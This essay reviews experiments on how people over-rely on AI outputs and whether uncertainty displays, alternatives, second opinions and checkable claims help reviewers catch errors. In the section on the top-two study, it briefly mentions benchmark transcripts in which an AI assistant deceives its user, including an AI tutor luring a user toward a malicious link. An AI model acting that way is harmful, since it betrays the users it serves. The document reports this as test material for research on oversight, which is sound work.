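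A drill meant to find over-reliant individuals has to record their names, and staff who fear for their jobs have a strong incentive to reject anything doubtful, which raises F and spoils the measurement. To compare formats, the hospital only needs to know which judgements came from the same person. It can replace names with random codes before anyone looks at the data, and promise in advance that no manager will ever see an individual's score.

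## The case for stating uncertainty

Suppose a doctor has time to check only one in five AI-drafted replies against the patient's chart. If the system marks the drafts most likely to be wrong, the doctor can check those and send the rest. The marks also make it easier to disagree with the system, because a doctor who overrules a diagnosis marked "low confidence" can cite that label. Stating uncertainty could therefore make errors quicker to find and less awkward to reject, without changing anyone's pay, training or authority.

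Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI chatbots for *When Should I Trust This?*, and 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure of its medical advice. In a separate set of eight interviews, one user said a confidence rating would help them decide "how much research I should put in myself".

A stated doubt does not by itself make a rejection credible. If a doctor rejects every draft that the system marks as doubtful, a colleague who can see the marks learns nothing more from the rejections. To make a rejection credible, the doctor still has to find the error and say what it is. The case for stating uncertainty is therefore stronger when reviewers respond to the doubt by looking for evidence than when they treat it as reason enough to reject.

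### Numbers, phrases, colours, highlights and abstentions

A system can express doubt as a number ("85% confident"), a phrase ("I'm not sure, but"), a traffic-light colour, or highlights on the doubtful words or lines of code. It can also abstain (decline to answer).

People disagree about what confidence percentages measure, even though numbers look like the most precise way to state uncertainty. Some people Warren and colleagues interviewed took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was right, or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the chatbot had already double-checked the answer, so the reader didn't need to. Several switched between meanings mid-interview. A reviewer who reads "85%" as "verified" will check much less than one who expects 15 out of every 100 such answers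 to be wrong.

The format of a confidence rating may matter less than designers hope. In Warren and colleagues' main experiment, 5,151 American adults each rated a screenshot of a chatbot's answer to a question about gardening, physics or the dose of a medicine. Some screenshots showed a confidence rating as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence beside some source icons. People gave high-confidence answers an average accuracy rating of 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers 3.62, a small gap given that the percentages shown were 85% and 30%. The format made no significant difference. But participants were judging the answer to a question they hadn't asked, with nothing at stake, and a reviewer whose name goes on the reply may take a low rating more seriously.

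### Calibration, and why it isn't enough

A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right. The table below shows 1,000 answers from an invented system with perfect calibration.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 570 | 30 | 95% |
| 80% | 300 | 240 | 60 | 80% |
| 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
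| All answers | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% |

Researchers usually summarise calibration as the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy. They group answers by stated confidence, measure the gap in each group, and weight it by the number of answers in the group. The result for this system is zero, but a reviewer who checks only the 50% answers will miss 90 of the 140 errors, and half the answers they check will be right. A system that stated 86% for all 1,000 answers would also be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would be useless for deciding what to check.

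The reviewer needs confidence ratings that discriminate between right and wrong answers, as a good reviewer does. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The system in the table scores 0.76, and the one that always states 86% scores 0.5.

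Real systems resemble the one in the table. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews published results and finds that most AUCs for realistic factual questions fall between 0.70 and 0.85. AUCs in this range are a particular problem for abstention. If the system in the table declined to answer whenever its confidence was below 95%, its error rate would fall from 14% to 5%, but it would withhold 290 right answers along with 110 wrong ones. In the paper's harsher example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the valid answers, which someone then has to produce from scratch. Abstention makes most sense for answers that are about as likely to be wrong as right. For the large middle group, a visible warning is usually better than no answer.

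### What readers infer from a model's wording

A language model's internal probabilities contain some information about which of its answers are wrong, but ordinary prose conveys little of it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers and explanations from three older models and estimated how likely each answer was to be right. The models' own confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, barely better than guessing. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Longer explanations made them more confident but no better at judging which answers were right. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) similarly found that language models systematically fail to express their uncertainty.

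Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with a version of "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers were more confident when the wording expressed more certainty. To estimate the effect of honest wording, the researchers kept only the judgements in which the phrase happened to match the model's internal confidence. In this subset, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

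But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate. Across those experiments, when people departed from the model's answer they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. A reviewer who can send a draft back has an easier task, because they only need to know that something is wrong. A warning may do very little for a reviewer who must also write the replacement but lacks the relevant knowledge.

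People who can look things up have a better chance of acting on a warning. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them search the web. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. Half of the answers shown to one group began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", half of those shown to another began with an impersonal phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems", and the third group saw no such phrases.

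People who saw the first-person phrases answered 72.8% of questions correctly, compared with 63.9% of people who saw no phrases. People who saw the impersonal phrases scored 67.9%, which was not significantly better than seeing no phrases. People without AI did best, at 74.2%, though this AI was wrong far more often than a real product would be. The next table separates the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, counts any answer that differs from the AI's as a rejection, and adds the discrimination score d′.

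| What people saw | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubts on any answer | 33.0% | 11.5% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a doubt | 43.6% | 7.8% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a doubt | 52.0% | 10.8% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a doubt | 32.8% | 5.2% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a doubt | 48.0% | 16.9% | 0.91 |

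Kim and colleagues attached the phrases at random, so a doubt was no more likely to appear on a wrong answer than on a right one. Within the first-person group, the doubt made people slightly more suspicious but almost no better or worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, as expected from a random warning. The difference between groups was larger. People who sometimes saw a first-person doubt also caught more of the errors that came without one, perhaps because the occasional warning made them trust the whole system less. These rates are estimates from an exploratory analysis of only eight questions, so the small differences mean little.

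A real system would be designed to express doubt about its wrong answers. Suppose it attached first-person doubts to 70% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones, giving an AUC of 0.75. If people reacted to each answer as they did in the experiment, they would reject about 49% of the wrong answers and 8% of the right ones. Both rates are better than 33% and 11.5%, but about half of the errors would still get through. People without AI got 65% of the same questions right.

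Some participants used the expressed doubts to direct their checking. In the first-person group, 34% reported searching the web themselves after an answer that expressed doubt, compared with 23% after a plain one. Of the 186 people who saw either kind of uncertainty phrase, ten said they had disagreed with the system because it was uncertain, a reason that gives a colleague nothing to check. A few thought the phrases were there to avoid liability or to make the system seem human, a belief that gives them little reason to check anything.

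First-person doubts also made people less willing to use the system (an average of 2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 in the group that saw no doubts). A company that sells an AI product therefore has a commercial reason to leave doubts out. Microsoft, where most of Kim's team worked, still recommends first-person phrases in its design guidance, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and need testing with the product's actual users.

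### Highlighting the doubtful parts

A reviewer can't tell from a single rating which part of a long answer to check. Highlighting can show this if the system highlights the right things. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) gave 30 programmers three short Python programs containing mistakes made by an AI, and ten minutes to fix each. Each programmer worked on one program without highlights, one with highlights on code fragments to which the model had assigned a low probability, and one with highlights on fragments that other programmers had tended to change.

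The low-probability highlights did not help. A model may assign a low probability to a new variable's name because many names would work, and the highlights often fell on correct words such as "class" and "return". Highlights based on likely edits worked better. Programmers finished in 8.6 minutes on average with these, compared with 9.6 minutes with the low-probability highlights and 9.3 with none. They changed 65% of the fragments marked as likely edits and 26% of those marked as improbable. Their code passed 50% of the tests, compared with 38% without highlights, though with so few programmers this difference could easily be chance.

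These results are probably near the best that highlights can achieve, because the highlights were close to an answer key. Vasconcelos and colleagues first had nine other programmers correct the same programs, six to each program, and then highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) addresses the harder problem of predicting which lines and fragments of new code will need changing, using a collection of faulty AI-written programs and their repairs.

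Even a near-perfect highlight can lead programmers to stop looking for errors too early. One program was supposed to convert numbers to base seven but added an extra zero to every result. Only that zero was highlighted, and deleting it made the program pass every test the programmers had. The program still failed in one unusual case, which nothing on the screen pointed to.

Evidence on highlighted text is less encouraging. In the large experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), marking uncertainty on individual words made people agree with the AI more without making them better at detecting its errors. With a more structured display, which the study calls relation-level uncertainty, people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking. Warren and colleagues describe an earlier study in which highlighting uncertain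 passages reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. Highlighting can thus make people more or less suspicious of the AI, and neither study is good evidence that it helps them tell correct answers from wrong ones.

### A traffic light for doctors

The most direct test on doctors is the randomised trial in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In it, 72 physicians trained in AI each worked through six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to set realistic expectations, and a rating for each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic light. The rating was the average of judgements by three language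 models from different families.

Blinded reviewers graded the physicians' diagnostic reasoning. The group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial in Pakistan, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points. If the two trials are comparable, the cues recovered roughly half of that loss.

The trial tested both cues together, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Because the benchmark figure was the same for every case, physicians could not use it to identify which recommendations were wrong, though it may have led some to read more critically. The traffic light could flag the flawed recommendations, and it probably accounted for most of the effect.

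The headline score also combines the sound and flawed cases, so it does not show whether physicians made less use of correct recommendations. If the cues had no effect on the three sound cases, scores on the three flawed ones must have risen by 15.2 points. But a gain of 20 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 4.8 on the sound ones would produce the same overall result. The difference matters to a hospital because most of the advice its doctors receive will be sound.

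The warnings in this trial came from other models, so they were closer to a second opinion than to a system's statement of its own uncertainty. Those models judged the text after errors had been planted in it, so their ratings could reflect the errors, while ChatGPT's original confidence could not. In normal use, however, models trained on similar material may make the same mistake, and the light would then be green. The trial is good evidence that physicians respond usefully to a warning that is usually right, but weaker evidence that a hospital could produce such warnings for errors a model makes on its own.

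### Confident errors

The main objection to all these displays is that a reviewer who sees doubt on some outputs will pay less attention to the others. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring uncertainty in individual passages, acknowledges that people may assume unhighlighted text has passed a check. The danger is greatest with methods that measure uncertainty by asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers. If the model repeats the same false claim every time, the claim receives a very low uncertainty score, and the display steers the reviewer away from it.

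People spend less time checking when a system is confident. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, paid 1,501 people to judge whether statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Each statement came with a calibrated GPT-4o estimate of the probability that it was true. People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the estimate was 100% than when it was 50%, which is reasonable.

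Yet the same people also followed the AI too little. When its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had accepted it. This was mostly because they trusted their own information too much. Of the statements they rated as certainly false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting their distrust of the AI would add only 0.1 points. An earlier study of radiologists found the opposite pattern, so professionals may underuse confident predictions for a different reason.

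In a second experiment, people who saw the AI's estimates judged 72.3% of statements correctly, compared with 68.9% for people who saw none. People who saw three broad levels of confidence instead of exact estimates did just as well, at 72.5%. The researchers displayed each level as a percentage, so the result doesn't show that colours work, but it suggests that a traffic-light display need not lose much useful information.

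Advocates answer this objection by pointing out that reviewers never check everything, so the choice is between directing their attention and leaving it to chance. On the calibration table's figures, a reviewer who checks 400 of the 1,000 answers at random will see about 56 of the 140 wrong ones, while a reviewer who checks the 400 with the lowest confidence will see 110. The second reviewer will miss all 30 errors marked 95%, about 12 of which random checking would have covered, but will see about 66 more of the other errors. On these figures, displaying confidence is worthwhile unless an error marked 95% does more than five and a half times as much damage as one marked lower.

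This reply assumes that reviewers spend the time they save on the doubtful outputs, but Agarwal and colleagues' participants did not. Compared with people who saw no estimates, they spent 7.0 seconds less on statements the AI rated very likely true, 4.4 seconds less on those it rated very likely false, and no extra time on the uncertain ones. If reviewers who used to check every output start checking only the doubtful ones, the display saves time but adds errors, which may or may not be a good trade.

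In that experiment, the lost effort reduced the accuracy of people's own judgement by only an estimated 0.1 percentage points overall, but by 2.7 points on statements that the AI rated as very likely false. The most accurate arrangement let the AI decide the confident cases alone and gave people the rest, which raised accuracy from 72.3% to 74.9%. Advocates can fairly conclude that human attention to confident outputs sometimes adds very little. But hospitals rarely have either of the researchers' advantages, which were some 42,000 statements with known answers for calibrating the AI and a task in which every mistake counted equally.

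Random checks of confident outputs are probably a better safeguard than understating confidence. Warren and colleagues found that trust fell most when a confident answer turned out to be wrong, and suggest that cautious ratings may be safer. But a system that marks too many good outputs as doubtful gives reviewers more to check, and they may learn to ignore the marks, as clinicians do with excessive alerts. Checking 60 of the 600 answers marked 95% would find only about three errors, but repeating the check every month would show whether about 95% of such answers were still correct.

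## The case for showing alternatives

A reviewer who knows that an answer is doubtful still needs something to put in its place, which the readers in Steyvers's experiments often lacked. Showing a second answer could help, because it may be the replacement the reviewer needs. The reviewer can then choose it instead of having to find the mistake in the first answer and work out a correction. This reduces the extra time that rejecting takes (k in the decision rule). The reviewer can also look for errors where the two answers differ.

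Alternatives may also make it less awkward to reject the system's top suggestion. A doctor who picks the system's second diagnosis hasn't contradicted the system, and can point to the list if anyone questions the choice.

### Five ways to show an alternative

The table shows how five designs might have presented the case from Biro's experiment in which the child had ketoacidosis but the draft was about stomach viruses.

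| Design | What the doctor might see | What the doctor does |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked shortlist | 1. Stomach virus. 2. Ketoacidosis. | Picks one or rules out both |
| Evidence for and against each hypothesis | Vomiting fits both. Constant thirst points to ketoacidosis. | Weighs the evidence and reaches a diagnosis that the system hasn't given |
| Contrastive explanation | A virus rather than ketoacidosis, because the child has no history of diabetes | Tests the fact on which the choice depends |
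| Second opinion | Another model recommends going to hospital | Notices the disagreement and settles it |
| Opposed arguments | One model argues for rest at home, another for hospital | Judges which argument is stronger |

The contrastive explanation here argues against ketoacidosis because the child has no diabetes diagnosis, but some children develop ketoacidosis before anyone knows they have diabetes. A doctor can therefore reject the draft and give a reason that any colleague could check. Picking the second item from a shortlist is just as quick, but it doesn't record a reason. A contrastive explanation depends on the system naming the right alternative, though. An explanation of why the child has a virus rather than food poisoning would not have helped.

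### The top-two study

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tested a shortlist of two answers on the questions where a reviewer should matter most. They assembled 1,886 questions, ranging from graduate-level science to transcripts in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered each question 20 times, and the researchers took its most common answer. For the test, they used 122 of the questions on which the model was least confident. The participants were paid fact checkers, not experts, and could search the web. One group worked without the model's help. Another saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, and could choose either or give their own.

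A third group had help with subtasks. The model split each question into smaller ones, about nine on average, and passed those it was unsure of to a person. It then combined all the answers into a final one.

| Share of final answers that were right | Model right (46 questions) | Model wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Top two answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Subtask help | 35.8% | 20.5% |

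The two suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.213). On those questions, 61% of people took one of the suggestions, and 22% of them were right, evidently because the suggestions sometimes included the correct answer even though the model's usual answer was wrong. People who rejected both suggestions did slightly better, at 28.9%. When the model was right, people rejected both 23% of the time, so rejection was only 1.7 times as likely when the model was wrong, compared with a ratio of about 5.5 for Duolingo's proctors.

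People who saw the suggestions did no worse on the questions the model got wrong than people without help, so Xu and colleagues' conclusion that the suggestions caused overreliance is a little harsh. But people with suggestions barely outscored the model alone, with 38.3% against 37.7% across all 122 questions. They lost the equivalent of about 18 questions that the model had right and recovered about 19 that it had wrong. Nobody in the experiment saw just one suggestion, so it can't show how much the second one contributed. The researchers' reading of individual questions suggests that it contributed less than it could have, because people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

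Subtask help did not produce the same lopsided gains, perhaps because people never had to choose between finished answers. But on the questions the model had right, it did 25.1 points worse than showing the top two answers, and on the others the difference was not significant. Much of the problem was how the model divided the questions. In one transcript, an AI tutor giving a gardening lesson tries to get the user to click on a malicious link. The model produced ten subtasks about gardening, and none of them involved checking whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

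### Shortlists for doctors

Doctors are trained to list the possible diagnoses before settling on one, so a shortlist should suit them. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases. One group had no AI. The other three saw GPT-4's output as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

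When GPT-4 offered a single diagnosis and it was wrong, radiologists gave the same diagnosis 25% to 31% of the time, depending on whether its explanation was sound. When GPT-4 offered a list and the first item was wrong, they followed that item 63% to 80% of the time. They were no more likely to follow a correct first item (75% to 88%) than a correct single diagnosis (81% to 90%). The list therefore seems to have made radiologists worse at telling right diagnoses from wrong ones, the opposite of what its advocates expect. However, GPT-4 was wrong on five cases in one format and seven in the other, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap.

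Overall accuracy with the list was only 2.5 points higher than without AI, which was not significant. A single diagnosis with its reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points.

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the four extra diagnoses make the first more persuasive because a list of five looks complete. They cite research showing that people overlook missing branches in fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. The extra diagnoses may also act as decoys. Marketing researchers have long known that adding a plainly inferior product can increase sales of the one it resembles, and a diagnosis ranked above four others may look better tested than one shown alone. A designer can check whether the alternatives are worth showing by counting how often one of them is right when the first diagnosis is wrong. GPT-4's alternatives included the right diagnosis in three of seven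 such cases.

### When the right answer is missing

Reviewers who reject an AI's first answer can choose the right one from a list of alternatives only if the list contains it. Harada, Katsukura and colleagues (2021), in *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, chose 16 cases so that an AI's list of ten diagnoses included the right one in half of them. When the list included it, the 11 doctors who saw the list were right in 84.1% of cases, compared with 72.7% for the 11 who didn't. When the list omitted it, the doctors who saw the list did worse, at 30.7% compared with 38.6%. Neither difference was statistically significant in this small trial. A follow-up analysis, *Effects of a Differential Diagnosis List of Artificial Intelligence on Differential Diagnoses*, found that doctors who saw the list wrote down more of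 the AI's diagnoses, though senior doctors and those who distrusted AI were more reluctant to do so.

If Harada's estimates are about right, such a list does more good than harm when it contains the right diagnosis more than about 41% of the time. Working systems have not always exceeded that threshold by much. *Incidence of Diagnostic Errors Among Unexpectedly Hospitalized Patients* reports that only half of one system's top-ten lists included the right diagnosis. In *Effects of Combinational Use of Additional Differential Diagnostic Generators*, the figure was 46% for one system's list, 57% for two systems' lists combined and 65% for three, though the combined lists were much longer to read.

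Even a far better list can make reviewers less likely to reject wrong answers, because the list looks complete. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a two-item list contains the truth in 80 of 100 cases, 60 times in first place and 20 times in second. Reviewers who see only the first answer accept it 90% of the time when it is right and reject it half the time when it is wrong. Reviewers who see both answers pick the first 85% of the time when it is right and the second 60% of the time when that is right, but they reject both in only a fifth of the cases where neither is right. In both setups, reviewers who reject wrong answers then find the truth half the time.

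| | Cases | Right decisions, one answer shown | Right decisions, two answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 60 | 54 | 51 |
| Second answer right | 20 | 5 | 12 |
| Neither right | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 65 |

With a second answer to choose from, reviewers get seven more cases right, but they get six more wrong among the 20 where neither answer is correct, approving a wrong answer 16 times instead of 10. In the software's log, these approvals would look like careful review because the reviewers chose between options. If they rejected two wrong answers as readily as one, the total would rise to 68. A "neither" button as prominent as the other two might help, and any planted-error test of a shortlist should include cases where every item is wrong.

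Designers can also let the length of the list vary. In conformal prediction, they run the model on past cases with known answers and set a cut-off score that, say, 95% of the true answers exceed. For a new case, the system lists every answer above the cut-off, so an easy case may get one item and a hard one six. In an experiment with 450 people, *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) compared these lists with fixed-length ones that contained the true answer equally often. People were more accurate with the variable lists on all three tasks. They were also fastest with the variable lists on two tasks, but on the third, people with no list were faster, since reading a list takes time.

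The 95% figure holds only while new cases resemble the old ones. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) included hard images of a kind the model hadn't been prepared for, and the longer lists for these averaged about 91 labels. On these images, people who relied on their own judgement and a search tool seemed more likely to find the right label than people given these lists.

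### Second opinions

A second opinion comes from a separate adviser, so it may contain different errors from the first. Suppose two advisers are each right 75% of the time on yes-or-no questions and make their mistakes independently. They are right 90% of the time when they agree, but each is equally likely to be right when they disagree. A reviewer can therefore treat disagreement as a reason to look harder, but can't use it to choose an answer.

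Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, had people decide whether film reviews were positive or negative, with advice from an AI that was right on 15 of the 20 reviews. Some people also saw another person's judgement. These second opinions reduced overreliance and increased underreliance, and accuracy did not change significantly. For a typical participant and review, the study's regression implies that people without a second opinion rejected 21% of the AI's wrong answers and 13% of its right ones. People whose adviser usually agreed with the AI rejected 45% and 33% when that adviser disagreed with it. The disagreement therefore led people to reject more of the AI's answers, but they were no better at telling wrong answers from right ones (d′ was 0.33 without a second opinion and 0.32 with a disagreeing one).

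In another experiment, Lu and colleagues told some participants that the second opinion came from a different AI, which made little difference. The median participant in the first experiment finished in about three minutes, too little time to read 20 reviews of nearly 300 words each, so the results apply more to hurried reviewers than to careful ones. In a third experiment, participants could request a second opinion. When the adviser usually agreed with the AI, those who asked at least once relied less on wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. But these participants had selected themselves, and participants as a whole showed the same trade-off as before.

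Showing people advice from more AIs may improve their decisions, up to a point. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) had people make a prediction, see advice from one, three or five AIs that were each 70% accurate, and then decide. People made better decisions with three AIs than with one when predicting incomes and whether speed daters wanted to meet again, but not significantly better ones when predicting reoffending. Five AIs did no better than three on any of the three tasks. The next table covers panels of three, in cases where the person's first answer differed from the majority's.

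| Task | Panel | Wrong majority rejected | Right majority rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Unanimous | 21% | 10% |
| Income | One dissenter | 60% | 54% |
| Reoffending | Unanimous | 42% | 46% |
| Reoffending | One dissenter | 75% | 69% |
| Dating | Unanimous | 32% | 41% |
| Dating | One dissenter | 65% | 63% |

A dissenting adviser made people more likely to keep their own answers, almost as much when those answers were wrong as when they were right. Dissent can still improve decisions because independent advisers disagree more often when the majority is wrong, so people tend to become more suspicious of the majority when they should. But when five AIs split three to two, their advice did not improve people's accuracy on any task.

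Reviewers also see when the advisers agree. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people whether used cars were overpriced. The AI combined an assessment based on photographs with one based on specifications. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and half also saw the two assessments. The researchers chose the cars so that the AI was right 75% of the time whether or not its assessments agreed. When the assessments agreed, seeing them reduced the share of wrong verdicts that people rejected from 37.5% to 25%, and the share of right verdicts they rejected from 29% to 20%. Seeing them disagree had almost no effect. In real systems, agreement is usually evidence of accuracy, so trusting it is often sensible. But Mishra and colleagues reasonably suggest showing the separate assessments only when they conflict, and telling people what the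 conflict implies about reliability.

A devil's advocate always argues against the recommendation. *Don't Just Translate, Agitate* (2025) proposes using language models in this way to challenge explanations of an AI's output, and describes an earlier experiment in which groups found such a model useful for developing appropriate trust. Their finding it useful is weak evidence that they caught more errors. Because the advocate always objects, an objection doesn't indicate whether the recommendation is wrong. Reviewers have to judge the arguments, but Lu's participants mostly reacted to the disagreement itself. Having two models argue for opposite answers would at least avoid presenting either answer as the recommendation, but a reviewer who can't check their claims may side with the better-written argument.

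### Evidence without a recommendation

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) proposes removing the recommendation. In this approach, called "evaluative AI", the system may filter out unlikely options or suggest new ones, but the reviewer decides which hypotheses to explore and asks for the evidence for and against each, so there is no answer to accept by default. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a Google DeepMind study, offers some support: help that didn't include a verdict did not significantly lower raters' accuracy when the model was wrong.

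*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) applies the idea to skin cancer, with a tool that shows which features of an image count for and against each diagnosis. The tool scores each feature by its weight of evidence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's probability if the diagnosis is true and its probability if the diagnosis is false. A feature found in 60% of melanomas and 20% of other growths is three times as common in melanomas, so its weight is positive. If the percentages were reversed, the feature would count against melanoma by the same amount.

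Experiments on showing alternatives have had mixed results. In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) found that people made more accurate decisions and relied less on the AI when given weighted evidence than when given a recommendation, though they missed slightly more of its good advice. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) found no significant improvement, but its system displayed evidence only when people asked for it, and they made little use of it. Miller's design deliberately leaves this choice to reviewers, but those who don't ask have only their first impression to go on. Showing the evidence for the two or three most likely diagnoses from the start would take away some of that control, but reviewers would probably read more of the evidence.

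## The case for claims that can be checked

Evidence helps a reviewer reject an answer only if it can show that the answer is wrong. Advocates of checkable claims argue that people accept wrong answers mainly because checking takes too long. Suppose a drafted reply tells a patient that their blood pressure is under control. To check this, the doctor has to open the chart, find the recent readings and compare them. If the draft quotes the last three readings with their dates and links each one to the chart, the doctor can check the statement in seconds and reject it if the readings contradict it.

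Making claims easier to check lowers c in the decision rule, so more checks are worth making. It also makes rejections more credible, because a doctor who finds a reading of 160/95 in the chart can point to it as evidence for rejecting the claim.

### What makes a claim checkable

A claim is checkable if finding out whether it is right takes a reviewer much less work than producing the answer would. It has to be specific enough to be either true or false, such as "your last three readings were below 130/80" rather than "your blood pressure is under control," which leaves room for argument. It also needs a quotation from its source or a test that someone can run, such as one that a program passes or fails. A quotation is better than a paraphrase because software can confirm that the quoted words appear in the source.

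Checking must also be quicker than redoing the work. Let a be the chance that the AI is right, v the time a check takes and w the time the reviewer would need to do the task alone. A reviewer who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones spends v + (1 − a) × w on average, which is less than w when

v < a × w

If an AI is right 80% of the time and a task takes ten minutes, checking the AI's answer must take less than eight minutes to save time. But most reviewers are more tempted to accept the answer unread, which takes no time, than to ignore the AI, so the check must also be quick enough to satisfy the decision rule.

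*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations of an AI's answer improve decisions only when they let people verify the answer. It compares useful explanations to the certificates of NP-complete problems. These problems can take a very long time to solve, but their solutions are quick to check. One example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may mean trying a vast number of combinations, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each link once.

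Most explanations in AI research instead show which words or features influenced the model most. Fok and Weld give two examples that look identical on the screen. A highlighted sentence in a biography of Einstein settles where he was born, if the source is trustworthy, but highlighted praise for the special effects in a film review doesn't settle whether the critic liked the film, because the critic may go on to call it terrible. For a single decision, it also matters little whether the explanation describes the model's real reasoning. For example, a valid path through a maze proves that the exit is reachable, however the model found it.

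To support the argument, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In five of these, the explanation made the answer checkable, and in all five people with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24, and in those three, people who saw only the AI's answer and its confidence also did better than either alone. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations counted as checkable after the results were public. The five results with checkable explanations also came from mazes and question answering, which have definite answers to check.

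If checking is easy enough, even a very inaccurate AI can help. In another of their examples, an AI identifies only 10% of images correctly, but the user can always tell when it is right. Someone who would score 80% alone scores 82% with the AI's help, and someone who would score 50% alone scores 55%.

### Mazes with the answer drawn in

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the effort of checking an AI's answer affects how much people overrely on it, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to say which of four exits a maze led to, with a recommendation from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot tests did about as well, at 83.5%. Whenever the AI was wrong, the path to the exit it recommended went through a wall.

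The first experiment varied the size of the maze. Some people saw only the recommended exit, and others also saw the path highlighted on the maze. On small mazes, the highlighting made no difference to how often people accepted a wrong exit, presumably because they could solve the maze themselves just as quickly. On the largest mazes, of 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the path accepted wrong exits clearly less often. The researchers had expected the highlighting to help on medium mazes too, but found no clear effect.

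In the second experiment, people read the path as a list of directions ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The directions contained the same information as the highlighting but took much more effort to follow, and people who had them accepted wrong exits about as often as people with no explanation. This is probably the best evidence in the series that the effort of checking matters, because the two explanations differed in little else.

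A third, exploratory experiment made errors more obvious by changing the colour of the highlighted path after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people shown this version accepted a wrong exit. But software that can make this colour change has already found the error and should reject the answer before a person sees it. The result is therefore weak evidence about errors that only a person can recognise.

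People also accepted fewer wrong exits when they were paid more. In the fourth experiment, 114 people earned either one cent or 50 cents for each maze they got right. Highlighting the path had a larger effect than the fifty-fold rise in pay (2.47 against 0.93 on the scale of the study's statistical model). In the last experiment, people could give up part of their pay to see an explanation. They gave up about 19 more credits in every 100 for highlighting than for written directions, and about 17 more for highlighting on medium mazes than on small ones. People therefore seem to have some idea of how much work an explanation saves them.

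These explanations were ideal because every error showed up as a broken wall. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos acknowledges that developers have few methods for producing explanations that are much easier to check than the task is to do, and suggests building more.

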